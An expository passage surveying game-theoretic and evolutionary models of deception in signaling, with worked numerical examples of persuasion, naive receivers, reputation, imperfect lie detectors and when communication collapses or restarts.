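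To measure how much the senders' messages revealed, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's color and the guesses a perfect Bayesian would make from those messages. A correlation of 0 means the messages were useless, and 1 means they revealed the color completely. Each subject played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the results below are from the last ten.

| Chance that the announced rule applies | Free to misreport: predicted | Free to misreport: observed | Able only to withhold: predicted | Able only to withhold: observed |
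|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't, as the theory predicts. Senders also broke their word when they could. In the group that could misreport and whose announced rules had an 80% chance of applying, those rules had an average correlation of 0.43, and the secret revisions had one of 0.02. Receivers seem to have expected this. When the announced rule was certain to apply, they were 40 percentage points more likely to guess red if it implied that a "red" message was more likely true than false. When the rule had only a 20% chance of applying, the difference was 6 points.

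Many senders didn't see how commitment could help them. In the same 80% group, about 30% of strategies amounted to saying "red" whatever the color, both in public and in secret. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness. A sender who announces this strategy can't persuade the receiver, who then knows that the message carries no information about the color. About 46% of strategies were close to the predicted ones.

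The receivers were also harder to persuade than the judge. Few switched their guess exactly when the odds became even, so a sender facing them did best by revealing more than is optimal in theory, with a correlation of about 0.60 instead of 0.50. Misleading signals can benefit the sender under full commitment with real people, but the best rule misleads receivers less often than in the model.

### Can a public rule deceive?

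The view that only miscalibrated beliefs are false is strongest here. The prosecutor publishes his error rates, whereas a poker player has to work out how often an opponent bluffs. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the sender's choice of rule also fixes what the messages mean. "Guilty" means only that this investigation, with its known flaws, produced that result, which is true whenever the judge reads it. McWhirter's conditions for misuse can't hold either, because the judge already knows how this sender uses the signal.

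In the basic model, the prosecutor doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty. He sees the same report as the judge and ends up with the same probability of guilt. If the judge is misled about an innocent defendant, the prosecutor is equally wrong, so he can't be hiding the truth. The school with a coarse grading policy, by contrast, may know that a student is weak and still award a pass.

However, knowing the rule does not protect the judge in a particular case. Without the report, she would have acquitted the innocent defendant, but with it she convicts, as the prosecutor wanted. Compared with either silence or full disclosure, the report makes her belief less accurate and benefits the prosecutor at her expense, which satisfies the biologists' definition of deception. Sobel's definition also suggests deception, since the report "innocent" would have given her a more accurate belief, although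 the prosecutor is not free to choose it.

A medical screening test might detect every case of a disease but also give a false positive for 3 in 7 healthy people. If doctors publish these rates and use the test because they have no better one, they are not deceiving anybody, even though a healthy patient who tests positive has been misled.

Suppose instead that 4 in 7 prosecutors report honestly and the other 3 always write "guilty". The judge knows these proportions but can't tell the prosecutors apart. She sees each report as often as under the published rule, forms the same beliefs and convicts the same number of innocent people. Most people would say that the dishonest prosecutors deceive her, even though she knows the proportions.

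The prosecutor's rule is open, like the screening test, but it has the same purpose as the dishonest prosecutors' reports. A doctor would switch to a test with fewer false positives, whereas the prosecutor could have had one and chose these errors because they lead to convictions. The false reports look deceptive if deception is a matter of function, as Artiga and Paternotte hold, because their function is to produce false impressions of guilt. They don't look deceptive if deception means exploiting a mistake about the sender, because the judge makes no such mistake.

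Publishing the rule keeps the judge from being wrong about the prosecutor, but a stricter standard of proof would protect her much better. If she could bind herself to convict only at a 90% probability of guilt, the investigation that won him the most convictions would produce about 33, 30 of them of guilty people, and she would get about 97 verdicts right instead of 70. She too would have to commit in advance, because her payoffs would otherwise lead her to convict whenever a report left her 60% sure of guilt.

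## Can lying last when some receivers are naive or do not know the sender's strategy?

The judge knew how the prosecutor produced his reports, and the adapted male fireflies responded correctly to how often a flash comes from a predator. People who hear a sales pitch or a stock tip often have neither advantage. Some take the words at face value, and even careful listeners may not know what kind of sender they face. A sender can deceive these receivers by almost any definition of deception. It is less clear whether such receivers persist after selection or experience has changed the population.

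### A forecast that runs four too high

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model of vague reports to include receivers who believe whatever they hear. Their main application is a stock analyst whose firm wants business from the companies the analyst rates. They cite evidence that such analysts are too optimistic and that some investors discount their advice much more than others.

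As in the manager's game, the analyst knows the right amount to invest, $\theta$, but wants the investor to invest $\theta+b$, and both have squared losses. Here, though, $\theta$ has no upper or lower limit. With probability $a$ the investor is naive and invests exactly the figure in the report. Otherwise the investor is strategic and takes the analyst's reporting strategy into account.

Suppose the analyst always adds $k$ to the truth. A strategic investor subtracts $k$ and invests $\theta$, which is $b$ less than the analyst wants. A naive investor invests $\theta+k$, which is $k-b$ more than she wants. If she adds slightly more than usual, both kinds invest slightly more, so she gains from the strategic kind and loses from the naive kind. With squared losses, the size of each effect is proportional to the distance, so she has no reason to change her habit when

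$$(1-a)\,b=a\,(k-b)\quad\Rightarrow\quad k=\frac ba$$

With a bias of 1 and a 25% chance that the investor is naive, every report is 4 too high. Strategic investors still invest the right amount, while naive ones invest 4 too much, which is 3 more than the analyst wanted. Her average loss is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. She would lose only 1 if she reported honestly and everyone believed her, but she can't sustain that because, like the manager, she would then gain by exaggerating.

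| Chance that the investor is naive | Inflation of the report | Naive investor's loss | Analyst's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 9 |

The analyst exaggerates more when fewer investors are naive, because only the fear of misleading naive investors too much restrains her. If there were none, she and the strategic investors would keep trying to outguess each other, and her figures would rise without end. If a quarter of investors are naive, her inflation rises from 1 to 1.75 to 2.31 as each side adjusts to the other, and eventually settles at 4.

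This is a strict equilibrium between the analyst and the strategic investors, because she has one best figure for each amount and, since every figure is in use, they have one best reading of each figure. Naive investors are not at equilibrium, and the model assumes that they stay naive.

Strategic investors benefit from the presence of naive ones. They learn the exact amount, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's game they would learn only a range. The harm to naive investors has the same effect as a penalty for lying. In a footnote, Kartik and colleagues add that this works even if no investor is naive, as long as the analyst thinks the investor might be.

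A little skepticism doesn't help naive investors much. If they always subtract a fixed amount from what they hear, the same calculation shows that the analyst adds that amount to her inflation, and they end up just as far from the truth as before.

The analyst does better if her report goes to a whole market and she cares only about average investment. She still inflates by $b/a$, but the average investment is now $\theta+a\times b/a=\theta+b$, exactly what she wants, however few naive investors there are. Her loss is zero, compared with 1 for honest reporting. Kartik and colleagues conclude that firms may not separate research from banking voluntarily, although they would have a reason to if all investors were strategic. Mandatory separation would protect naive investors without hurting strategic ones.

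These exact solutions require that the amount have no upper limit. If there is a limit, the analyst cannot keep exaggerating near it, so the highest amounts all get the same report. According to Kartik and colleagues, the fraction of amounts that get this report becomes negligible as the range of amounts grows. In a companion paper, *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani also found an equilibrium with inflated language, in which naive receivers are deceived and the average act is biased.

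### When the bolder claim gets the milder response

*Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) allows for naive receivers and for senders who are honest even when lying would benefit them. Strategic senders then exaggerate, using the same few messages in many different states. This makes strategic receivers skeptical, and they may even respond less strongly to a bolder claim.

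A made-up hiring round shows how this can happen. Suppose average applicants are worth 1 to an employer, good ones 2 and outstanding ones 3. Twenty applicants are good and four are outstanding, and they all truthfully say so. The other sixteen are average and will say anything to look better. If all sixteen claim to be outstanding, a strategic employer values an applicant who makes that claim at only (16 × 1 + 4 × 3) / 20 = 1.4, but values one who claims to be good at 2.

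If half of employers are naive, the exaggerators get an average valuation of 2.2 by claiming to be outstanding, compared with 2 by claiming to be good. They therefore keep telling the bolder lie, although every strategic employer trusts it less. If fewer than 3/8 of employers were naive, some of the exaggerators would gain by switching to "good".

### Lying about what one will do

The analyst lies about a fact, but a sender can also lie about its intentions. The leading example in Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) is the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies placed a dummy army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais, then landed in Normandy. Each side's gain in such a game is roughly the other's loss, so fully rational Germans would have ignored the dummies.

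Vincent Crawford (of Crawford and Sobel) assumes that many players instead use level-k reasoning. The simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes it. Players at each higher level respond as well as they can to players one level below. Crawford also includes some fully rational players who know how common each type is.

If rational players are rare, a rational sender uses whichever message fools the most common kind of receiver, and this is essentially the only equilibrium. If rational players are common on both sides, they randomize, and the outcome is the same as if nobody could send messages. So naive players make lying possible in this model only when there are enough of them. The analyst's lies, by contrast, grow as naive investors become rarer.

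A rational receiver can defend the wrong place without any false belief about how often the sender feints. Suppose an undefended landing at Calais would hurt the Germans twice as much as one in Normandy. A rational commander should then defend Calais if the chance of a landing there is more than 1/3, even if he thinks Normandy is the more likely target. He would lose to a rational attacker who feints at Calais and lands in Normandy.

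Lecture slides by Crawford (2019), *Deceived while Rational*, give an example of deception by a truthful signal. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao must choose between an easy main road and the terrible Huarong Road. His pursuer lights campfires along the Huarong Road and waits there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a bluff, takes that road and walks into the ambush. He would have escaped if he had been either more naive or one step more suspicious.

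### Correct beliefs about too broad a category

A receiver can also hold accurate beliefs about the average and still be wrong in every important case. David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel built a theory of deception on this idea in 2010. As Kartik and colleagues describe it, some players understand others' strategies only coarsely, although equilibrium still partly determines their beliefs.

Suppose a financial adviser makes eight small recommendations and two large ones to each client. The small ones are always sound, and the large ones always serve the adviser at the client's expense. A client who treats all ten as one category learns that 80% of the recommendations are sound. That figure is correct, so more experience of the same kind will never contradict it. But the client then gives each large recommendation an 80% chance of being sound, though none of them are.

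The client would detect the adviser's deception just by keeping separate records for small and large recommendations. The deception can last because the client has no obvious reason to separate them.

### Does selection remove credulity?

If naive investors had fewer offspring, or if people copied the more successful, credulity would be in trouble in the analyst's game. Naive investors lose $b^2/a^2$ and strategic ones lose nothing, so the replicator equation gives

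$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\frac{b^2(1-a)}{a}$$

As naive investors become rarer, the lies they believe get bigger, and the investors die out faster and disappear completely in a finite time. Once they are gone, the lie that depended on them has no limit, and communication goes back to vague ranges.

The result changes if strategic thinking takes effort. Suppose that effort lowers an investor's payoff by 4 and the analyst's bias is 1. When all investors are naive, the analyst adds only 1 to her reports, so each investor loses 1. Becoming strategic would avoid that loss but lower the investor's payoff by 4, and the analyst already gets exactly the investment she wants, so nobody benefits from changing. This is a strict equilibrium in which every investor holds a false belief, and it can persist because each lie reduces an investor's payoff by less than the effort of correcting for it would.

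Subtracting 1 from a number is easy, though. If investors can pick up that habit at no effort, it spreads, the analyst raises her figures, and the equilibrium breaks down. The result is more plausible where the right correction varies from case to case, so that investors have to work it out each time.

Credulity can also survive because new people keep arriving. If novices replace the 5% of investors who leave each year, and take three years on average to learn, about 13% of investors are naive at any time. With a bias of 1, the analyst's reports are then nearly 8 too high. Novices don't inherit their credulity, so selection against investors who lose money doesn't eliminate it. Similarly, molting keeps producing soft-shelled stomatopods that bluff.

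Checking a claim also has a cost. Suppose half the watches on a market are fake. A buyer loses 1 by buying a fake and can have a watch checked for 0.1. A seller gains 1 by passing off a fake as genuine and loses 2 if caught. At equilibrium, sellers lie about one fake in nine, so 10% of claims that a watch is genuine are false, and buyers check a third of these claims. If lying were rarer, checking would cost more than it saved. Halving the price of a check halves the share of false claims, but some lies remain as long as checks cost something.

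Similar reasoning explains why animals respond to alarms that are often false. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of capuchin monkeys, notes that high rates of unreliable signaling can be stable if ignoring a true alarm does great harm and responding to a false one does little. If ignoring a real predator is 100 times as harmful to a monkey as running away, it should run even when 98 alarms in 100 are false. Drongos, African birds that give false alarms to steal food, benefit because other animals respond in this way. According to *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, pied babblers protect themselves better by responding to drongos' alarm calls, but must tolerate the false ones.

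These animals benefit overall from responding, even though they may look gullible. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, give this benefit as the condition for signals at equilibrium. When receivers don't benefit overall, the deception is temporary. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* models plants that warn their neighbors of attack. In this model, selection can favor false warnings because they make competitors waste resources on defense. But it then favors plants that ignore warnings, so the deception doesn't last.

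Other listeners can also keep a receiver believing. Earlier models had one receiver per signal, as Zimmer (2006) explained in *The New York Times*, but real signals usually reach more than one. Bluffing persists in the model by Rowell and colleagues partly because several kinds of listener hear the same signal, and the signaler may want to attract mates and deter competitors at once.

The earlier hybrid game, in which a quarter of low-quality senders bluffed, can illustrate how a second audience matters. Suppose the receivers are females, and a rival male overhears the signal. He does best to retreat if the signaler has more than a 1/3 chance of being strong, and his retreat is worth 0.1 to the signaler. The females' caution still limits bluffing to a quarter of weak males, so half of all signalers are strong and the rival always retreats. He would do worse by standing his ground, even though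 half of the males he retreats from are weak. Because a bluffer now gains 0.1 from the rival's retreat, females accept 20% of signalers instead of 30%.

The ability to deceive can evolve along with vulnerability to deception. In Heller and Mohlin (2019), *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, individuals differ in their preferences and sophistication. Sophistication directly lowers fitness, but it gives an individual some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated partner about its own preferences and intentions. When deception fails, the partners see each other's preferences.

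Heller and Mohlin found that in almost all games, only outcomes with the highest total payoff can be stable. Under mild further assumptions, such an outcome is stable if and only if the gain from betraying a partner, multiplied by the probability that deception works, is smaller than the payoff lost by having the ability to deceive. Suppose two partners get 3 each by cooperating, and one who betrays a cooperator gets 5. If the ability to deceive lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and deception works 20% of the time, a deceiver gains 0.4 on average but loses 0.5, so cooperation is stable. If deception works half the time, the average gain is 1, and cooperation is not stable.

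Some special games do allow deceivers and dupes to coexist. Heller and Mohlin's example is Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which one player's win is the other's loss. Suppose there are three equally common levels of sophistication, each level always beats those below it, and each step up reduces a player's payoff by 2/3 of the stake. Players at the bottom lose to two thirds of the population. Players in the middle win as often as they lose but have 2/3 deducted, and those at the top win 2/3 on average but have 4/3 deducted. The deceivers' winnings only offset these deductions, so all three levels end up with −2/3 and selection does not remove the gullible.

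### When a thousand reports don't help

Receivers can reason perfectly and still not know how a sender produces its messages. In the earlier games, they could learn a population's average habits by meeting many senders, but those averages help little with a single newspaper or official whose motives they don't know. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, show that such a sender can mislead rational receivers even if they see an unlimited number of its messages.

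Suppose a source reports on several studies of a drug, and each study is right 75% of the time. An honest source reports every result accurately, so 75% of its reports are positive if the drug works and 25% are if it doesn't. A promoter who always wants people to take the drug can ignore the studies and make 75% of the reports positive at random. Readers who see that 75% of reports are positive know that either the drug works or the source is a promoter, but they can't learn which from more reports.

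Suppose a reader initially gives the drug a 50% chance of working and the source an 80% chance of being honest. After a long run of reports, 75% of them positive, the reader gives the drug an 83% chance of working. If the drug is useless and the source is a promoter, the reports have moved the reader further from the truth, as the promoter wants. Cheng and Hsiaw call this a mimicking equilibrium.

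In a mirroring equilibrium, the dishonest source wants readers to be wrong whatever the truth, so it reverses every result, like the hostile witness who points away from the object, but repeatedly. If 75% of reports are positive, either the drug works and the source is honest, or the drug is useless and the source is hostile. A reader with the same starting beliefs as before now becomes 80% confident that the drug works. A reader who trusts the source just as much but starts with only 10% confidence in the drug rises to 31%, and thinks the source is probably hostile. Both readers have reasoned correctly from the same reports, but they now disagree more than they did at the start.

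Cheng and Hsiaw prove that deception can last only if one of the two possible senders wants receivers to know the truth. If neither did, receivers would ignore every message, so a dishonest sender can mislead them only because it might be the honest one. The equilibrium can't be strict, because some patterns of messages, such as 60% positive reports, are never sent. But learning from the messages doesn't undermine it, because they fit an honest sender and a dishonest one equally well.

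Doublespeak persists even when receivers can pay to check the facts. Only some of them find checking worthwhile, much like the watch buyers who check a third of all claims, and that is too few to change which senders can mislead. Concern for reputation has a larger effect. If senders also want receivers to think well of them, mirroring equilibria become rarer, while fully honest equilibria and those in which receivers learn nothing both become more common. Cheng and Hsiaw also show that a policymaker may prefer to limit how many messages a source can send, because unlimited messages make it easier for a bad source to convince receivers.

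### How trusting are people in experiments?

In a 2006 experiment, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang varied the conflict of interest between senders and receivers, from a level at which Crawford and Sobel's model allows full honesty to one at which it allows only babbling. Less information got through as the conflict grew, but senders told more of the truth than the model predicts, and receivers relied more on what they were told. Kartik and colleagues cite the experiment, which also documents differences in how strategically people respond to the same message.

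Wang repeated the test with Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer in 2010, and Crawford describes the design and results. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message from 1 to 5, and the receiver then chose an action from 1 to 5. The receiver did best by matching the number the sender saw, while the sender wanted an action equal to that number, 1 higher or 2 higher, depending on the treatment.

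| Sender's bias | Most informative equilibrium | What subjects did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full honesty and full trust | No significant departure from equilibrium |
| 1 | Sender reveals only whether the number is 1 | Exaggerated, but revealed more; receivers trusted too much |
| 2 | Messages carry no information | Exaggerated, but messages still rose with the number; receivers trusted too much |

Crawford explains the results with level-k reasoning. A sender who reasons one step beyond honesty adds the bias to the true number, a sender who reasons two steps adds it twice, and receivers at each step subtract the exaggeration they expect. The subjects' choices closely matched one, two or three steps of this reasoning. Because they start from the truth and stop after a few steps, their messages remain partly truthful even though lying is not penalized.

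Even when nobody says anything, people can miss what another person's behavior reveals. Crawford describes a betting game that Isabelle Brocas and colleagues tested. One of three equally likely states, A, B or C, occurs. Player 1 learns only whether it is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A. If either passes, both get 10. If both bet, they get the payoffs below.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
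| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Player 2 should pass in A, where betting pays nothing. So when player 1 knows only that the state is A or B, player 2 should accept a bet only in B, where player 1 gets just 5. Player 1 should therefore pass unless the state is C. But then a bet can take place only in C, where it pays player 2 just 5, so player 2 should pass too. In theory no bets take place, yet half of the subjects bet. A player 1 who ignores what player 2's acceptance implies expects an average of 15 in A or B, and so thinks the bet is good.

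The reason people are so truthful and trusting matters for stability. Lafky, Lai and Lim designed an experiment to separate three possible causes: a preference for telling the truth, concern for the other player, and differences in strategic thinking. A dislike of lying lowers a liar's payoff and need not fade with practice, whereas shallow reasoning might. Blume, Lai and Lim acknowledge in a survey of communication experiments that trying to control subjects' payoffs with money leaves out many psychological and moral motives.

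Most of the evidence for level-k reasoning comes from people's first responses to unfamiliar games. Crawford accepts that players can learn an equilibrium if they repeat the same game often enough. In the experiment of Fréchette and colleagues, senders who could misreport and whose announced rules rarely applied revealed no information by the last ten rounds. The games differ too much to compare directly, but this result suggests that mostly newcomers may trust too much, and new investors enter the stock market every year.

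## When receivers learn to distrust a signal, does communication collapse?

Stock analysts can go on exaggerating because new investors keep arriving. If the same receivers stay and learn, they may stop listening altogether, and a signal that nobody acts on can't deceive anyone. Whether this happens depends mainly on what the sender loses when receivers stop listening.

### The boy who cried wolf

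In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy keeps calling the villagers to fight off wolves that aren't there, and when a wolf does come they ignore him. Suppose a wolf threatens the flock on 10% of nights. Climbing the hill takes the villagers 1 unit of effort and, if there is a wolf, saves sheep worth 5 units. They therefore lose 4 by ignoring a true alarm and 1 by answering a false one. The boy always calls when there is a wolf, but he enjoys company, so he also has a reason to call when there isn't one.

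Let $p$ be the prior probability of a wolf and $q$ the fraction of quiet nights on which the boy calls. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wolf}\mid\text{call})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

If the villagers lose $h$ by ignoring a true alarm and $f$ by answering a false one, they do better to answer as long as the probability of a wolf is above $f/(f+h)$, which is 20% here. Putting the two together gives the highest rate of misuse that the signal can survive:

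$$q^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{h}{f}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 4\approx 0.44$$

| Quiet nights with a false call | Calls in 100 nights | Share of calls with a wolf | Villagers' gain from answering, per 100 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100% | 40 |
| 20% | 28 | 36% | 22 |
| 44% | 50 | 20% | 0 |
| 60% | 64 | 16% | −14 |
| 100% | 100 | 10% | −50 |

At first the boy is honest and the villagers answer every call. False calls bring him company, so he makes more of them. The villagers' gain from answering shrinks steadily, but answering remains their best response until he calls falsely on 44% of quiet nights, so he gets no warning. Beyond that point they do better to stay home.

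The villagers stop responding to the signal while it still carries information. If the boy calls on 60% of quiet nights, a call still raises the probability of a wolf from 10% to 16%, but the villagers respond only if it is at least 20%.

Misuse doesn't settle at the threshold either. Suppose there are many such villages, and the more successful strategies among boys and among villagers spread under the replicator dynamics. At the start, 1% of boys call every night, the rest are honest, and 90% of villagers answer calls. If company is worth 1 to a boy, more than 99.9% of boys call every night by the time the villagers have stopped answering. Lying keeps spreading past the threshold because many villagers still answer, and it doesn't decline afterwards because a boy loses nothing when his call is ignored.

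The boy who cried wolf always wants company, just as Guo and Shmaya's seller always wants a sale, so his calls can't stay informative at equilibrium. He doesn't gain when villagers stop believing him, because he loses his sheep when a wolf comes. But if villagers judged all boys by the average, an honest boy would lose his sheep too.

### What stops the slide

Communication does not collapse if too few senders want to misuse the signal. Suppose only 30% of boys are lonely and the others dislike visitors on quiet nights. The lonely boys call every night, so villagers hear false calls on 30% of quiet nights. The villagers still gain 13 per 100 nights by answering, so they answer, and the lonely boys fool them every quiet night. This equilibrium is strict, like the one with cheaters whose signals cost little.

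If every boy is lonely but the effort of calling lowers his payoff by 0.3, misuse settles at exactly the 44% threshold, in a hybrid equilibrium where villagers answer 30% of calls. The call stays in use, but the villagers gain nothing from listening, as in the earlier hybrid game.

Villagers who climb the hill also find out whether the boy lied. They could fine him more than their company is worth to him, or they could ignore him for good after one lie. Suppose they ignore him, and a rescue is worth 5 to him. Honesty brings him 0.5 a night on average, while a lie brings him 1 that night and nothing afterwards. He stays honest if he values each night at least two thirds as much as the one before.

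Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that such threats are credible. Once the boy has lied, the villagers get 0.4 a night less by ignoring him than by going back to the honest arrangement, and he gets 0.5 less. Both sides would rather start again, so if he expects the villagers to forgive him, the threat doesn't deter him. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that when the two sides can renegotiate, no equilibrium gives the receiver a payoff close to the best it could get if threats were binding. Their result requires only that the receiver has a different best act in each state, that the sender sometimes prefers an act other than the receiver's best one, and, in games with infinitely many states, a continuity condition.

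A compromise can survive renegotiation. The boy might tell the truth while the villagers agree to visit him on some quiet nights. Or he might call a little too often, and the villagers might act as if they believed him even though they know this. False signals persist in the second arrangement, but the villagers aren't fooled. They accept some unnecessary visits in exchange for information.

### Spending a reputation

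The threat of losing trust restrains a sender only while future trust is worth more to the sender than a lie today. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who doesn't know the sender's motives, so the sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. The paper also describes when the sender gains by using that credibility to deceive.

Suppose a general receives two reports from a spy, who is loyal with probability 60% and otherwise works for the enemy. Each report is about which of two equally likely roads the enemy will use. The general gains the stakes by guarding the right road and loses them by guarding the wrong one, and a disloyal spy gains whatever the general loses. The stakes are 1 for the first report and 10 for the second.

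A disloyal spy who lies in the first report gains 1, but the general then knows the spy is disloyal and ignores the second report. A disloyal spy who tells the truth in the first report loses 1 but can then gain 10 by lying in the second. So disloyal spies give an accurate first report, as loyal ones do. The general learns nothing from it and still thinks there is a 60% chance that the spy is loyal. Even so, the general should follow the second report, because doing so gains 2 on average.

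A dishonest spy in this game does better by waiting to deceive whenever the later stakes are more than twice the earlier ones. A long record of accuracy on small matters is therefore weak evidence that a spy will be honest about a large one. Both reports help the general on average, so generals who dealt with many spies would not learn to ignore the reports.

In Sobel's model, a disloyal spy can deceive the general only once because the lie is certain to come out. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque extend the model to senders whose own information is unreliable, such as insiders and financial gurus. Even an honest guru is sometimes wrong, so a false tip doesn't prove dishonesty. They conclude that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out", and that restrictions on insider trading may be needed.

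Noise protects a liar. Suppose honest gurus are wrong 10% of the time, while opportunists reverse one tip in five and so are wrong 26% of the time. If listeners start out 60% sure that a guru is honest, one wrong tip lowers their confidence to 37%, and five correct tips in a row restore it.

Noise delays the loss of trust but doesn't prevent it if an opportunist keeps lying at this rate. After 50 tips, listeners would typically think there is less than a 1% chance that the guru is honest. To keep deceiving listeners for longer, the opportunist has to lie less often when trust is low, or find new listeners.

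Reputation can also partly replace the public commitment of the prosecutor who designs an investigation. In *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, Best and Quigley (2016) study a long-lived sender who faces a series of short-lived receivers, with a noisy check on the sender's information after each period. They find that the sender can do as well as with full commitment only if the best rule to commit to is an honest one. Reputation is a poor way to enforce the prosecutor's quota of false reports, because a judge who discovers a false report can't tell whether it was within the quota.

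### An imperfect lie detector

Receivers sometimes get evidence of deception before the truth comes out. A phishing filter warns of a suspicious email as it arrives, and a liar may hesitate or contradict themselves. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick et al., 2018) adds a detector to a two-state cheap-talk game in which the sender always wants the receiver to guess wrong.

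Without a detector, the receiver learns nothing from a sender that wants it to guess wrong. Suppose the two states are equally likely, both errors are equally bad for the receiver, and a detector flags 90% of lies but also 30% of true messages. At equilibrium, the sender tells the truth three quarters of the time. The receiver believes every unflagged message and disbelieves five in six flagged ones. It guesses right 75% of the time whether the sender lies or tells the truth, so the sender gains nothing by lying more or less often.

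When the sender lies and the detector misses it, the probability the receiver assigns to the true state falls from 50% to under 5%. Undetected lies mislead the receiver this much because the detector makes signals worth believing.

In this equilibrium the fraction of messages that are lies is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the detector's false alarm rate and $\beta$ is the share of lies it catches. If the detector caught every lie but also flagged 30% of true messages, 23% of messages would still be lies. False alarms let some lies succeed because the receiver can't disbelieve every flagged message.

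With a more cautious detector, which flags 70% of lies and 10% of true messages, the sender instead lies three quarters of the time. The receiver disbelieves every flagged message and one in six of the others, and again guesses right 75% of the time. Pawlick and colleagues call this pattern a falsification convention and the earlier one a truth-telling convention. They prove that detectors that favor catching lies lead to more honest messages than those that favor avoiding false alarms.

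The detector is useless if the receiver is already confident enough. With the 90% and 30% detector, the receiver goes by the prior when one state has a probability above 75%.

In some of their numerical examples, the sender benefits from a more accurate detector. This can happen when being believed matters much more in one state than in the other. Suppose state A has a probability of 60%, and fooling the receiver is worth 10 in state A but only 1 in state B. Without a detector, the receiver always guesses A, so the sender gains only in state B and averages 0.4. With the 90% and 30% detector, the receiver is wrong a quarter of the time in each state, and the sender averages 1.6. The receiver also does better, guessing correctly 75% of the time instead of 60%.

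### How much common interest does a signal need?

Most senders are less hostile than the disloyal spy but not perfectly cooperative. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) measured how much the interests of sender and receiver must agree for signals to convey information when the signals don't themselves affect payoffs. They randomly generated games with three equally likely states, three signals, three acts, and payoffs between 0 and 99.

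For each state, they counted the pairs of acts that sender and receiver rank in opposite order. They averaged these counts over the states and rescaled the result to run from 0, when the rankings are always reversed, to 1, when they always agree. They then searched 1,500 games at each level of agreement for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts carry some information about the state.

The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest, from a small minority at the lowest level. It stayed below 100% even with full common interest, because in about one game in nine the same act is best in all three states and nobody needs a signal. The search method can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher.

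A few games had an informative equilibrium even though the two sides ranked the acts in reverse order in every state. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez give a simplified example, with the sender's payoff first:

| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

At equilibrium, the sender uses one signal in state 1 and another in state 3, and picks between them at random in state 2. The receiver does act 1 after the state-1 signal. After the state-3 signal, it does act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 with probability 1/3. The receiver would prefer act 3 in state 1, but the state-1 signal might also come from state 2, where act 3 would give it nothing.

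The acts carry 0.67 of a possible 1.58 bits of information about the state, but neither side gains from this. The sender's average payoff is 3 and the receiver's is 3.33, the same as if the receiver always did act 1. The receiver could switch to that without loss, and Godfrey-Smith and Martínez call the equilibrium very fragile.

The signals in state 2 are misleading by one measure. Whichever signal the sender picks, the probability of state 2 stays at 1/3 while the probability of one false state doubles to 2/3, which worsens the Brier score from 0.67 to 0.89.

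How much the sender's preferences depend on the state also matters. A sender that ranks the acts in nearly the same order in every state is like the shepherd boy, who always wants visitors. With three acts, however, a compromise is possible. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found that, with such senders, informative equilibria occurred most often at intermediate levels of common interest. When agreement is higher, the receiver's ranking also hardly depends on the state, so the receiver has little to learn.

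### Can communication restart?

After a collapse, the villagers ignore the boy and the boy calls without regard to wolves. Suppose a new generation of boys wants help with wolves but not company. The two sides now have the same interests, but they may not start communicating again, because a villager who answers calls while most are still meaningless will usually climb the hill for nothing.

A little random variation can help. Suppose senders switch to a random strategy at a small rate $\varepsilon$ and receivers at a small rate $\delta$. In a game with two states where both sides get 1 for the right act and 0 for the wrong one, we can calculate that pooling is unstable when

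$$\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}>\frac{4u^2}{1+u^2},\qquad u=2p-1$$

where $p$ is now the probability of the likelier state. When the rates are equal, communication restarts if $p$ is below about 0.79, in agreement with the result of Hofbauer and Huttegger. If receivers vary at least twice as often as senders, it always restarts, as Skyrms reports. Variation among receivers helps because some of them then respond to signals, which rewards senders for using them consistently. Variation among senders blurs whatever pattern has begun to form.

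Pooling may not be stable even though quiet nights have a probability of 0.9, because, as Skyrms points out, a rare event can matter more if its payoffs are larger. The villagers lose four times as much from missing a wolf as from a wasted climb, so wolf nights have a weight of 0.4 and quiet nights 0.9. If the boys' payoffs are in the same proportion, quiet nights behave like a state with a probability of 0.69, and trust would return. The collapse lasts as long as the boys want company, but it may end once they no longer do.

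Skyrms also shows that communication can restart if individuals tend to meet others who use the same strategy. In a game where the more likely state has a probability of 0.8, pooling becomes unstable when this tendency is about 0.45 on a scale from 0 (random meetings) to 1 (meeting only those with the same strategy).

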